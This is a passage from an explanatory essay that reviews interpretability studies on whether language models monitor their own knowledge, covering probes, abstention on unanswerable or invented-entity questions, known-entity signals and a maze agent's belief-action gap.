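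But output-probability confidence from the first phase is an imperfect measure of the evidence in the second. Two unreliable thermometers in the same room can each improve an estimate of its temperature, and verbal confidence might similarly be a second, noisier reading of the same evidence. Kumaran and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish it.

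There is also little sign that a separate evaluation catches errors the first process missed. A probe trained on Gemma's activations from just before it answered identified right answers with a discrimination of 59%, slightly below the 62% for the model's output probabilities. At least on these questions, the probe did not reveal better knowledge of Gemma's errors than the output probabilities did.

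The activations contained another signal that predicted abstention, with a discrimination of about 75% between the questions Gemma later answered and those it declined, even after accounting for question difficulty, subject matter and both kinds of confidence. The researchers don't know what this signal represents. It appeared while Gemma was processing the answer options, so it might reflect whether any of them looked plausible. If the signal is only weakly related to whether Gemma's answer would be correct, that would help explain why abstaining improved accuracy so little.

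### Information a model may not use

Three studies report what looks like the opposite pattern, in which a model contains information that it should act on but doesn't. All three depend on researchers reading that information from the model or drawing it out with extra questions. But a probe can read information that the network doesn't use, as the example of the numbers *a* and *b* showed. In that case, the model isn't failing to act on an assessment of its own.

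In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe perfectly separated the model's activations on 50 such questions from those on 50 questions about real things. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of 100 questions about invented things.

These two figures come from partly different questions. The probe was tested on obviously invented names, and a simple property of the name's representation, measured before the network had processed it, correctly classified 83% of the cases. Half of the set with the 70% failure rate consisted of subtler inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora. One of the study's detectors also separated well-known real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, so the signal depends on more than strange spelling. But it may measure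 how familiar a name is rather than whether the thing exists.

The study's main result is that the direction for detecting an invented name is nearly unrelated to the direction for refusing to answer. A direction is a pattern of changes across the model's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Between these two directions, it was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and no higher than 0.20 in three other models.

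The researchers built both directions from lists of words that might begin a reply. Both lists have "I" on the cautious side and "The" on the confident side, but they have "It" on opposite sides. If the words were otherwise unrelated and had equal weight, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11. The small but consistent similarity across models may therefore come more from the word lists than from the models. A detection direction built from activations rather than word lists had a cosine of −0.06, but many different directions can detect the same thing, so a low value for one doesn't rule out a connection through another.

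Galeone and colleagues found that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be controlled. Llama 3.2 1B has a similarly low cosine, yet it refused all the questions about invented things and answered those about real things, so some information about what exists must affect its refusals. Galeone and colleagues call the contrast between Gemma and Llama a double dissociation, but that would require a model whose monitoring fails while its control still works, and Llama seems to do both well.

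They also tested more directly whether Gemma uses the signal. Amplifying a component that responds to unfamiliar names didn't change how often Gemma refused, and removing the detection signal near the end of the network barely changed its next word. This suggests that the signal has little effect that late in the network, but it could have had an effect earlier.

Another of their results suggests that the link isn't missing. On every question, they pushed Gemma's activations by the same amount in a direction that combined detection and refusal. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones, but the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. If its refusals had no relation to what it knew, the push should have produced refusals for real things too. It seems more likely that Gemma was already closer to refusing the invented cases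 and that its criterion for answering was too low. The model may have kept answering the real questions because it had strong answers to them, but then its decision would still depend on how well it knows an answer.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting necessary information. They instructed the models to say "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. The five models in the main comparison did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems.

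To see whether the models had noticed the flaw, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept reasoning until it ran out of space, it correctly said "I don't know" at one of these points. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave a correct reason. But that request reveals that there is a flaw, so the models may not have noticed it before they were asked.

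Probes gave evidence that didn't depend on hints. By the end of the reasoning, most probes classified problems as answerable or unanswerable with more than 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the activations differed between the two kinds of problem, but not that the difference affected whether the models answered.

The models also gave "I don't know" a lower probability at the interruptions when they failed to abstain than when they abstained correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the problem but lacked the confidence to act. It is just as plausible that they were less sure there was a problem. Someone who suspects that a question is flawed but then decides it probably isn't has made a mistake unknowingly.

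An outside system could still use the signals. When Liu and colleagues monitored the activations during reasoning and prompted the models towards abstaining when a problem seemed unanswerable, abstention on the unanswerable problems rose to between 61% and 78%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. As with the system built around Sonnet 4.6, this result doesn't show that the model had made an assessment and ignored it.

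Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested action rather than abstention. They gave gpt-oss-20b a small maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to read the model's position and whether it had the key, and separately asked it about its surroundings. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway.

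These cases resemble a person acting against what they know, but there are only three of them. The reports also came from separate runs of the model, so the information may not have been active in the same way when the model chose its move. The broader measure of the gap compares the model's actions with the ones it should prefer given its apparent beliefs and goals. Okcu and colleagues had to infer the model's preferences from its past moves. The inferred preferences predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do.

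They also tried to change the model's choices. Adding a sentence that recommended its second-choice move usually made it switch, whereas a neutral sentence did so in about 10% of cases. Shifting the activations towards a target move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random shift. Replacing the whole activation pattern over the last few words of reasoning redirected the choice in at most 20.8% of cases.

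Okcu and colleagues point out that a failed attempt to control a model doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. The researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network or changed it too late. The sentence was more effective, but it doesn't show how the model uses its own beliefs, because it supplied a new recommendation, much as Theron supplied doubt in the text.

### Recognising a name

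Signals of whether a model recognises a person or thing are better evidence that information inside the model affects whether it abstains. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler components. Some components indicated whether the model recognised something, such as an athlete or a film, well enough to recall facts about it.

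Changing these components could make the model decline questions about things it knew, or make up facts about unfamiliar things when it would otherwise have declined. This meets the requirement that a signal affect some other part of the model's behaviour, so there is a reasonable case for calling it monitoring. The experiments do not show how much the signal contributes to ordinary decisions, because an artificial change may be stronger than any that occurs naturally.

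Ferrando and colleagues found the components in a model that had not yet received chat training, but the same components also affected refusals in the chat version. The researchers suggest that chat training adapted an existing mechanism for recognising things so that it also helps decide whether to answer.

The signal also interfered with later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about the named person or thing. This may help explain why amplifying a similar component had no effect in Galeone and colleagues' experiment. Their component was in layer 22 of 26, and the model may already have done much of the work of retrieving an answer by then.

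*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model has a "can't answer" response that is active by default. When the model recognises a name, a known-entity signal suppresses that response so the model can answer. The researchers suggest that many invented answers occur when the signal suppresses the response even though the model doesn't know the requested fact.

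This resembles the feeling of knowing in Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment, which came from familiarity with the numbers rather than knowledge of the answer. Similarly, a model may recognise a famous chemist's name without having learned which school she attended. Recognition is useful because people and models have usually learned more about familiar things, but it doesn't show that they have learned the particular fact being asked about.

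On this account, the model's control may be working when it makes up the chemist's school, because its decision follows the signal. The error would come from the signal, which measures the wrong thing. The model would then be more like people answering the misleading questions in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment than like a person who recognises an answer as doubtful and gives it anyway.

People can still catch the mistake once an answer comes to mind, by judging how likely it is to be right. The known-entity studies don't establish whether models make this second check, but Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. Gemma's activations at the end of a question, before the options appeared, contained almost no information about its later confidence. That confidence could be read from the activations only after the model had processed the options, so it is unlikely to have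 reflected only familiarity with the question. But the evidence for the two checks comes from different models and tasks, and a model that checks its answer when offered four options and an explicit way to decline may not do so when it has to produce the answer itself.
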